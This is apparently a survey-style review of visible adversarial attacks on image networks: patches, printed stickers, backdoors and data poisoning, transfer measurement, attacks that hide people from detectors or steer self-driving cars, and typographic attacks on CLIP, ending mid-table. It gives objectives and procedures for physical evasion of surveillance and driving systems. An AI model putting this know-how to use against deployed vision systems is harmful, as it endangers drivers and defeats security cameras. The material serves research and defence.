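# Visible adversarial attacks on neural networks: patches, backdoors and their transfer between models

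## Adversarial attacks without the imperceptibility requirement

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on a collection of examples. Such networks sort photographs, match faces and filter spam. Many do this well on ordinary inputs, but they can fail badly on inputs that an adversary has prepared, and in ways that look absurd to a person.

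Most research on adversarial attacks deals with changes too small for people to see. A smaller body of work studies visible attacks, such as a printed sticker, a misleading object or word in the scene, or a pattern that a network learned during training to treat as a signal. How much these visible attacks matter depends partly on why the invisible ones got so much attention.

### The norm-bounded problem

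The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from a photograph that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a label of their choice. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In tests on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% of the answers right, while computed changes about a sixteenth of that size made every answer wrong.

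Later work mostly turned the problem round. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, the attacker fixes the largest change allowed and looks for the worst result within it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, give the usual form:

maximise log P(t | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, t the wrong class that the attacker wants, and P(t | x′) the probability that the network assigns to that class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer instead maximises the network's error on the correct class. The max norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the cap on it. A typical cap is 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A change that stays within such a cap is called a norm-bounded perturbation. The cap can also apply to other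 norms, such as the ℓ₂ norm, which measures the straight-line distance between two images, or the ℓ₀ norm, which counts how many values differ.

Finding such a change can take little computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do it in one step. They compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change raises the network's error, and then move every pixel by ε in that direction. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce the best-known result, a panda that the network took for a gibbon. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain that the small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs even when ε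 stays the same, and an image has a great many pixels.

Attacks have been limited to small changes for two reasons. The first, given in the 2014 paper, is that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when a change is smaller than that. The second is that scoring a network on an input from outside the test set requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. An image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, insists that the limit was meant to solve this labelling problem, and that ε, the maximum size of the change, should be as large as possible while the class stays the same. He calls it a common misconception that the changes have to be imperceptible.

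### Do attackers need to hide?

Many papers that proposed defences justified them by the danger of invisible tampering. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for real cases of that danger. They found that well over fifty recent papers limited attackers to norm-bounded perturbations, and they asked which real attacker would be bound by that limit.

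Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or re-film a television screen because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer has to get an advertisement across and can draw the image from scratch. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera while guards look on needs a disguise that arouses no suspicion, which is a much weaker requirement than looking unchanged. A thief holding a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The last type of attacker must start from an image he did not choose and alter it so that nobody could tell the two apart. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case of this type. They concede that being hard to notice often helps an attacker, but it is not required for an attack to succeed.

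They criticise the most popular example in the literature, a stop sign with tiny modifications that fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

Gilmer and colleagues also object to using the norm as a measure of what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Defences tuned to the norm may also protect against little else. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It was designed to withstand max-norm changes of up to 0.3, but it failed every time when they altered only the background and left each digit perfectly legible. Drawing a straight line across the image at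 a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

The reply to this critique is that small perturbations make a clean test, whatever real attackers do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" and that passing the test proves nothing about more realistic attacks, but they argue that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against those attacks too. Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the critique, compares the norm-bounded problem to the fruit fly in biology because it is clear, difficult and good for basic research, though irrelevant to most practical purposes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer security problems if researchers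 cannot make progress on this one. Theorists are still working on it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the research is specified. The norm-bounded problem needs a realistic attacker if it is presented as a security claim, but not if it is studied as basic research. It is still disputed whether progress on this problem carries over to other attacks. The digit experiment favours the critics, but it tested one defence on one simple dataset, and that defence was never claimed to resist changes of this sort. The "almost certainly" in the reply also needs a qualification. It holds for an attacker who can edit every pixel, since that attacker can make small changes as well as large ones, but a person with a sticker cannot set the pixels of somebody else's camera. A network's failure on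 invisible noise is therefore weak evidence that it will fail on a sticker, so visible attacks need experiments of their own.

Brown and colleagues give a practical reason to use visible attacks. Many systems operate without anyone checking each input, so a conspicuous attack may go unseen. Even a person who notices a strange sticker, like the one they used to make image classifiers report a toaster, may take it for art. Their paper does not test this conjecture about how attackers and bystanders behave, but it is consistent with the pirates and spammers described above, who already work openly.

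### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training

Visible attacks fall into two families, which differ in when the attacker acts. In an input attack, the attacker acts after the network is trained and leaves its weights unchanged, but controls something the network will process, such as an object in front of a camera. One example is an adversarial patch, a visible, confined region of an image computed to change the network's output. Misleading objects and written words are also input attacks, and some of them require no computation.

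The other family interferes with the network while it is being made. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase, is present. Attackers usually plant it through data poisoning, which means putting altered examples in the training data. In the classic version, the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues, these examples tie a trigger to one output label. A well-made backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, the network's accuracy on untampered inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal it. Security taxonomies separate the two families. *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists "evasion", the field's name for input attacks, separately from data poisoning.

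An adversarial patch and a backdoor trigger can look identical in a photograph, where each may appear as an odd sticker in the corner that makes the network give a wrong answer. The attacker finds a patch by searching for a pattern to which an existing network already reacts strongly, and so has only limited control over how it looks. Brown and colleagues could push their patch towards a tie-dye design and keep much of its effect, but they could not have picked any picture they liked. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first and the network is then trained to respond to it, so the trigger can look quite ordinary. A patch may also work on a second network if that network happens to react to similar patterns, whereas a trigger should have no effect on a network that was not trained to respond to it.

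### Knowledge, aims and targets

A white-box attacker has access to the weights of the target network, while a black-box attacker does not. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black-box" inconsistently. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can send the network inputs and learn from its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a more restricted attacker, who sends the target nothing while preparing the attack.

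An attacker who lacks the victim model's weights computes the attack on a surrogate model, a network whose weights he does have, and then uses it on the victim model. The surrogate may be a public network, one he trained himself, or, if he can query the victim model, one he trained to imitate its outputs.

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong output, the target class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to enter a building secured by face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake him for someone with access, not just for someone else. An attack is universal if one pattern works on many inputs to the same network. Most norm-bounded attacks are not universal, because the attacker computes a new change for each image. A sticker must be universal if it has to work in scenes its maker has never seen.

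### What transfer means and how to measure it

Writers on visible attacks use the word "transfer" for three different results. A patch may work on images that were not used to compute it. It may still work when printed and photographed, despite changes in colour, camera angle and lighting. Or it may work on a victim model other than the surrogate, the network used to compute it. Brown and colleagues use "transferability" both when they photograph their printed patch and, a few lines later, when they try it on another company's phone app. A patch can achieve one of the three results without the others, so it is better to call the first universality, the second physical robustness and only the third transfer.

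Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer between models in the paper that named adversarial examples. They trained two small digit classifiers that differed only in the size of their hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. Examples computed on the larger network always fooled it and caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller one. Examples computed on the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% in the larger one. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the effect was real, though modest.

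In the same experiment, adversarial examples computed on the 100-unit network apparently had no effect on a crude linear classifier, which misclassified 21.1% of them and 21.2% of the untouched images. The same examples produced 6.6% errors on the 200-unit network, so comparing the error rates without accounting for errors on untouched images would misleadingly suggest that the attack transferred much better to the linear classifier.

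The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, should leave out mistakes that the victim model would have made anyway. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this by counting only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Other papers include these mistakes. For example, the "transfer success rate" in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) is the share of all altered images that the victim misclassifies.

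A success rate on the victim also mixes up two things, how strong the attack was to begin with and how much of that strength carried over. Dividing by the result on the surrogate separates them:

transfer rate = attack success rate on the victim model ÷ attack success rate on the surrogate model

If a patch succeeds in 80% of attempts on the surrogate and 20% on the victim, its transfer rate is 0.25. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead measures transfer with a conditional probability, so that the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate don't distort comparisons between settings.

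The transfer rate is a ratio of two success rates rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared an ordinary network with one that had also trained on adversarial examples. Attacks computed on the ordinary network caused 89.4% errors there and 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, a transfer rate of 0.22. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network caused 17.9% errors there and 40.9% on the ordinary one, a transfer rate of 2.3. The second rate is high because the adversarially trained network was harder to fool, not because the attack became stronger. A transfer rate is therefore of little use without the success rate on the victim network. An attack that works 2% of the time on both networks is useless, but its transfer rate is 1.

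## How an adversarial patch is computed and printed

An attacker computes an adversarial patch by pasting a picture into many photographs and adjusting the picture's pixels until a network gives the chosen wrong answer for most of the photographs. The network's weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues set out the standard procedure in 2017, and many later patches, including those on paper and clothing, are made with variations of it.

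### The patch objective

The procedure begins with a pasting operation, A(p, x, l, r). It takes a patch p, applies a transformation r such as a rotation or a change of size, and puts the result at place l in the image x. The patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the altered image in essentially this form:

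x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here m is a mask, a grid that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The attacker can change only the pixels inside the mask, but because the formula has no ε, those pixels can take any value from 0 to 1.

Brown and colleagues then look for the patch that does best on average:

maximise over p: E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))]

As before, t is the target class. E is the average over randomly drawn photographs x, places l and transformations r. Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal, because a pattern that depends on one background raises the average only slightly. Averaging over places and transformations means the sticker does not have to be positioned exactly. The logarithm gives extra weight to photographs where the patch does poorly, because raising the target's probability from 1% to 10% in one photograph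 counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100% in another.

The attacker estimates this average by sampling, since it can't be computed exactly. At each step, he draws a batch of photographs, pastes the current patch into each at a random place, angle and size, and runs the images through the network. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train networks, then gives the gradient for every pixel of the patch. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average, brings any value outside the range 0 to 1 back into it, and draws a new batch. This method requires the pasting operation to have a gradient too, which rotating and resizing do because each pixel of the pasted patch is a weighted mix of pixels in the original patch.

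The random transformations come from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues named the method expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, so they included those changes in the objective. They maximised the average of log P(t | r(x′)) over random transformations r, minus a penalty for how different the altered image x′ looked from the original after r was applied to both.

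"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first reports a test on 1,000 photographs, each altered to make a network output a randomly chosen target class. The random transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling to between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original size, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, the network output the target class under 96.4% of new random transformations.

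Athalye and colleagues extended the method to solid objects by treating three-dimensional rendering as one more transformation. For a given pose, each pixel in the rendered image is approximately a linear combination of pixels in the object's surface pattern, which makes the gradient easy to compute. They printed a toy turtle with a pattern designed to make it classified as "rifle" and took 100 photographs while moving around it. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, output "rifle" for 82 of them, another wrong class for 16 and a kind of turtle for 2. For a baseball with a pattern designed to produce "espresso", the classifier output that class in 59 of 100 photographs.

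The turtle still had to look like a turtle. Brown and colleagues kept the averaging but required resemblance only when they wanted a disguised patch. In that case they added the constraint ‖p − p₀‖∞ < ε, which keeps every pixel of the patch within ε of a starting picture p₀. The constraint has the same form as in the norm-bounded problem, but it compares the patch with the disguise rather than with the scene underneath. For their tie-dye sticker, they instead minimised the ℓ₂ distance to a tie-dye pattern and gave the patch the outline of a peace sign.

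### The white-box tests

Brown and colleagues used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In one white-box design, they computed a patch on a single network and tested it on that same network. In the other, they computed one patch on all five together and averaged its success across them. Fooling all five with one patch is harder, because a pattern that works on one network may have little effect on another. This is still a white-box attack, since the attacker uses the weights of every network tested. Another design left one network out when computing the patch, to test transfer.

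For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the network output "toaster". As a control, they did the same with a photograph of a real toaster, since a classifier could reasonably output "toaster" for an image that contains one. The computed patches worked far better than the photograph. The success rates are given only as curves against patch size. With 400 images, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between the patches and the photograph.

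Brown and colleagues also printed the patch computed on all five networks, using an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch next to the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. This one scene shows that a printed patch can work, but not how often. They advise readers who want to try the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

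A patch that has to work in any scene and at any position must be fairly large. *LaVAN* (2018), by Karmon and colleagues, shows that an attacker can use a smaller patch by dropping both requirements. They compute a separate patch for each image and keep it in one place, which *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes as usually away from the main object. Each step of the computation raises the probability of the target class and lowers that of the class the network currently ranks first. The patches measured 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. The network ranked the target class first in 91% of the tested combinations of image, target and position, and reached the confidence level they had set for that class in 79%.

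Those two rates come from patches whose values were not limited even to the range from 0 to 1, so no screen or printer could reproduce them. The rates show how sensitive the network is to a small region, but they are weak evidence of what a sticker of that size would do. Sharma and colleagues add that LaVAN patches lose their effect when rotated or moved, which is to be expected because the computation never averaged over angles or positions.

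### Why a small region can decide the output

A patch covers only a few per cent of the image, and the rest of the scene still contains plenty of evidence for the right answer. The linear model that Goodfellow and his co-authors used to explain invisible changes also helps explain patches. Suppose a greyscale image has 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel affects the target's score with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who may change each of the 50,176 pixels by 8/255 can shift the score by about 1,570 units.

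A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500 pixels, or about 5% of the image. If it moves each one by 0.5 in the right direction, the score shifts by 1,250 units. An average of 0.5 is reasonable because an attacker who sets each pixel to 0 or 1, whichever helps, moves it by half the range on average if the original values are spread evenly. The two kinds of attacker therefore have roughly the same influence. Their influence is equal when the patch covers 16/255 of the image, about 6.3%, which is a square with sides of 56 pixels.

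The example explains how a small area can have enough influence, but not how the same patch can work in different places. In a linear model each pixel has its own weight, so if a patch tuned to one corner were moved to another, it would meet different weights and its effects would largely cancel out. Brown and colleagues' patch works at random places. The convolutional networks they attacked make this possible because they apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a pattern that excites a filter in one corner will also excite it in the middle.

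Brown and colleagues suppose that a classifier must learn to pick out the most prominent item in a photograph, because ImageNet photographs often show several things but carry only one label. On their explanation, a patch computed to be classified as a toaster can be more prominent to the network than any real object. The way classifiers turn scores into probabilities also helps the patch, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and each depends exponentially on its class's score. With only two classes, a toaster score 4.6 units above the banana score gives a 99% probability for the toaster and 1% for the banana, however strong the evidence for the banana, so the patch doesn't need to hide the banana.

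They offer this as a belief, and none of their experiments isolates salience from other causes. The control does rule out one simple version, in which the patch works only because it looks like a toaster. Sharma and colleagues write that the salience claim did not hold up, and contrast it with LaVAN, which they describe as concentrating on weaknesses of the model. The two accounts may be similar in practice, because unless someone measures salience separately from the output, it is hard to tell whether a patch is more salient to the network than a real object or is exploiting a weakness of the network.

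An attacker can also exploit attention, the mechanism that combines information across the image in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. A common design cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights add up to 1 and, here too, depend exponentially on scores that measure how well the tokens match. If all scores are equal, each square gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one square's score is 5.3 units above the rest, it gets half of the weight, and at 8 units it gets about 94%. An attacker with access to the network can adjust a square's pixels to raise its scores, and because every token takes part in the averaging, the square's contents can affect every token within one layer.

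Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, cite earlier work in which manipulating one token was enough to disrupt a transformer's output significantly. They tested patches on four transformers they fine-tuned to decide whether an image contains a person. The patches made the transformers miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people.

These figures can't confirm the account of attention. The patches took up 30% to 60% of the image in the tests, and a patch that large can hide many people even if its pattern wasn't computed. The success rate also includes people the network would have missed without a patch. In an earlier test without patches, one of the four networks missed about 31% of the people.

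### From file to object

A patch that works as a file has to survive a printer and a camera. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and an optimiser left to itself has no reason to avoid the missing ones. Attackers therefore often add a penalty, the non-printability score, which goes back to work on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, use this form:

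NPS = Σ over patch pixels of min |p − c|

The score adds up the distance from each pixel colour p to the nearest colour c in a list of printable colours. Another version multiplies together each pixel's distances to all the printable colours, which also gives zero for a pixel that matches any one of them.

Athalye and colleagues used a 3D printer whose colour errors were large and varied from one print to the next, so a fixed list of printable colours would not have helped much. Instead, they treated the errors as another random transformation. While computing the pattern, they multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15, which made the pattern tolerate inaccurate printing. Brown and colleagues neither limited their sticker to printable colours nor simulated colour errors, and they suspect that this may have weakened it when they tried it on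 a phone app.

The second common penalty is for roughness. Computed patches tend to look like coloured static, and a camera some metres away blurs neighbouring pixels together. Total variation measures the differences between neighbours:

TV = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

Each pixel adds about 1.41 to the total variation (TV) in a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, but only about 0.01 in a smooth shading from black to white across 100 pixels. Minimising TV along with the attack's main objective pushes the optimiser towards larger blobs of colour.

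In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues included the penalty for another reason. When they shrank their patch to fit a person in a photograph, some of its pixels hardly affected the result, so the optimiser had almost no information on how to set them. The penalty solved this by linking each pixel to its neighbours.

Expectation over transformation accounts for changes in viewing angle, distance and light, but the attacker must choose how much variation to include. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image. Recent work uses ranges similar to theirs, though often somewhat wider. Cools and colleagues rotate their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, resize them to between 25% and 125% and vary the contrast by a fifth. They also slant the patches to imitate perspective and bend them along random creases to imitate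 cloth.

More variation during training does not always produce a better patch. Wu and colleagues expected simulated crumpling to help a pattern work on fabric, but patches trained with it did worse than those trained without it, even when tested as digital images. They think the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult.

### Glasses and stop signs

In an early physical attack, described in *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed a pattern onto spectacle frames so that a face-recognition system would either fail to recognise the wearer or mistake the wearer for somebody else. The mask has the shape of the frames. The attacker photographs his own face several times and looks for one pattern that gives the desired output across all the photographs. The pattern is therefore tied to the attacker's face, although it can target different people. A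 follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), stresses that the frames had to be printable on an off-the-shelf printer.

Glasses suit the attacker who has to get past both a camera and a guard, because nobody finds them suspicious. The test conditions were otherwise easy. Athalye and colleagues note that the photographs were taken head-on from a single viewpoint, and researchers working on road signs criticised the same experiment for its stable light and distance.

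That criticism comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who chose stop signs because a car approaches a sign from far away and at changing angles. Their attack adds a change δ to the sign inside a mask m:

minimise over δ: λ‖m ⊙ δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + r(m ⊙ δ)), t)]

J measures how far the network's output f is from the target class t, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes. The average is over images x of the sign, and r turns or shrinks the change to match the sign in each image. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their transformations, but Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs at different distances and angles because a simulation may miss physical effects.

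The researchers chose where to put the stickers in two stages. First they computed a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels, and noted which areas it altered. Then they drew a mask over those areas, shaped like graffiti or abstract art, and recomputed the colours within it. In the simplest version of the attack, they printed a poster of an entire altered stop sign.

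Eykholt and colleagues tested the signs on two networks they had built. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 common American signs, had a clean accuracy of 91%, and the target class was a speed limit of 45. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, and the target class was a speed limit of 80. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving tests, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour and used every tenth frame.

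| Altered stop sign | Network | Target class output, stationary | Target class output, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The percentages for stationary tests look more precise than they are, since 66.67% means 10 positions out of 15. Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures happened at 5 feet, the closest distance. Eykholt and colleagues compared the altered signs with clean signs, but not with signs that had plain stickers in the same places. That second comparison, called an occlusion control, would have shown how much of the damage came simply from covering parts of the sign. Its absence matters less for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, because there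 is no particular reason to expect plain stickers to make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the computation. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract-art stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which may be enough for an attacker. But a self-driving car has to find the sign before it can classify it, and these experiments did not test that step.

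The method also worked on household objects. A single sticker on a microwave made Inception-v3 output "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs, and one on a coffee mug made it output "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

Later sign attacks have tried to make the stickers less obvious. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, note that stickers over the number or arrow on a sign catch a driver's eye. They use an image-segmentation model to trace the sign's outline, confine the patch to a band along its edge, and penalise differences in colour and texture between the patch and the sign. They report success rates of up to 90% and say that printed versions kept working at different distances and angles.

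### Hiding a person from a detector

The networks described so far give one label to a whole image, whereas a detector draws a box around each object and names its class. An attacker can therefore try to make a detector miss an object that is there (a hiding attack) or report one that is not (an appearing attack).

An appearing attack has to produce only one convincing box, whereas a hiding attack has to suppress every box that would reveal the object. YOLOv2, a detector used in many of these studies, divides an image into a grid of cells, each 32 by 32 pixels, and makes five predictions per cell, or 2,000 for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object, and scores for the possible classes. Many of these boxes overlap the same person, and the detector normally keeps only the one with the highest score. Wu and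 colleagues explain that if an attack defeats only that box, the detector uses the one with the next-highest score.

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a square of cardboard, about 40 centimetres wide, that a person holds in front of the body. They minimised

L = α·NPS + β·TV + L_obj

where L_obj is the highest objectness score left in the image, and α and β set the strength of the two printing penalties. At each step they ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch in the middle of every person it found, ran the detector again and adjusted the patch. The detector supplied the boxes, so nobody had to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could use footage from the very place he intended to enter.

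They tried three versions of the loss and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still reported. Without a patch, recall was 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the ground truth. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87.14%, which shows roughly how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body. Minimising the score for the class "person" lowered recall only to 77.58%. Minimising the product of the class score and objectness lowered it to 39.31%, and minimising objectness alone lowered it to 26.46%.

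With the class-based loss, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear where the person stood. Such a patch may be little use to an intruder if the system raises an alarm for any unexpected object. Minimising objectness avoids this problem because it lowers the detector's score for whether any object is present.

All these recall figures come from patches that Thys and colleagues pasted in digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it generally worked well if held in the right position, but they give no success rate. They had always placed the patch in the centre of the body when computing it, and in the digital tests it mostly failed when it was off-centre.

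Wu and colleagues quantified their tests of printed patches. Their loss adds up the objectness scores of all the boxes instead of using only the highest, but ignores boxes already well below the detection threshold so that optimisation focuses on the rest. They measured average precision, a summary from 0 to 100 of how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. For YOLOv2, it fell from 63.6 on clean images to 10.7 with a patch computed on that network. A plain grey patch in the same position gave 48.0, and part of a Seurat painting that looked much like the computed patch gave 43.4. Neither covering the person nor the general look of the pattern therefore explains most of the drop.

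Wu and colleagues then printed posters and took photographs at 15 locations. As a control, they also held the YOLOv2 poster upside down, which keeps every colour and shape but reverses their arrangement. It performed poorly, and they take this as a sign that the pattern exploits something specific the detector has learned. The result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the computation only ever rotated the patch a little, so an upside-down one is outside the range it was made for.

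The posters were less effective than the digital patches. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing photographs of people and dressing them in small paper patches, then photographed the dolls. This removed the differences between a person and a flat picture but still used a camera. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on the full-size posters, which suggests that the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression cause most of the loss. Sweatshirts printed with patterns made to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector about half the time.

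A patch can also hide objects that it does not touch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes DPatch, a patch by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object in the image, wherever the patch is placed. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster sticker to make a detector report a toaster without affecting its detection of other objects, which may be right for their sticker. Versions of DPatch trained on the YOLO detector reduced its average precision across all classes from 65.70% to 0.02%. As with LaVAN, this result was obtained digitally. Sharma and colleagues note that the computation did not keep the patch's colours within the valid range, so it could not be printed.

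### Patches that steer a car

A screen, unlike a printed sheet, can show a different patch every second. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, use this to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attacker drives ahead of it with a display on the back of his car. Before the attack, he computes a set of patches, each meant to produce a particular steering response, such as a left turn of a certain sharpness. During the attack, a rear-facing camera films the victim's car, and if the car does not turn enough, the system switches to a patch with a stronger effect.

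Sun and colleagues also optimise the patch for the worst case instead of the average. While the optimiser adjusts the patch to bring the predicted path closer to the attacker's, it also adjusts the background and the navigation signals, within a small max-norm cap, to push the path away. A patch that works well on average can still fail in fog or at night. Such failures matter more on a long drive than in a single photograph, because the car has many chances to return to its route.

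In a driving simulator, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues also report successful hijacks with a small physical car. Neither result shows that the method would work on a commercial robotaxi, and the stronger version of the attack requires access to the car's driving model or one much like it. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to the stop-sign attack, that a bag over the sign would do the same job, applies less to this attack, though a fake diversion sign might still be easier.

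## Visible attacks made of objects, words and light

A fake diversion sign may mislead a car as effectively as a patch does, even though it contains no computed pattern. Handwritten labels, everyday objects, shadows and plain strokes of colour can also work as attacks. The attacker still makes some choices, such as the wording of a label or the position of a shadow's corners, but far fewer than with a patch, which has thousands of free pixels. These attacks might also transfer between models better than patches do, because networks trained on similar data may learn the same associations between words, objects and class labels.

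### Labels that override objects

A typographic attack needs only a pen and paper. In OpenAI's best-known example, shown in The Decoder, the company's image model CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The word "pizza" likewise made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza.

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a representation, a list of numbers that the rest of the system can work with. As Iranmanesh and Liu explain in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between each image and its own caption, and lowered it between that image and the other captions in the batch. To classify an image x, CLIP compares it with one short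 text per class:

predicted class = the c that maximises cos(I(x), T("a photo of a c"))

Here I is the image encoder and T is the text encoder. This training doesn't reward the image encoder for distinguishing an object from its written name. The caption of a shop photograph may well include the name on the shop's sign, so an encoder that recognises the letters will match the image and caption more easily. At classification time, a written "iPod" therefore pushes the image towards the text "a photo of an iPod".

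In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for this overlap inside CLIP. One neuron they found responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it "piggy bank". *Dyslexify*, a later paper, locates a set of attention heads that carry the text's influence, in the second half of CLIP's layers. Attention heads are small units that move information between parts of the image. Switching these heads off improved performance on images with added text by up to 22.06%, without retraining. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a neuron's response to words, because it shows that changing the heads changes CLIP's performance.

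### The same notes on many models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) measured how widespread the weakness is. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it, producing 1,162 images of 660 kinds of object. To control for occlusion by the note, the researchers made a second version of every image by painting over the writing in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

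| Model | Accuracy, blank note | Accuracy, written note |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
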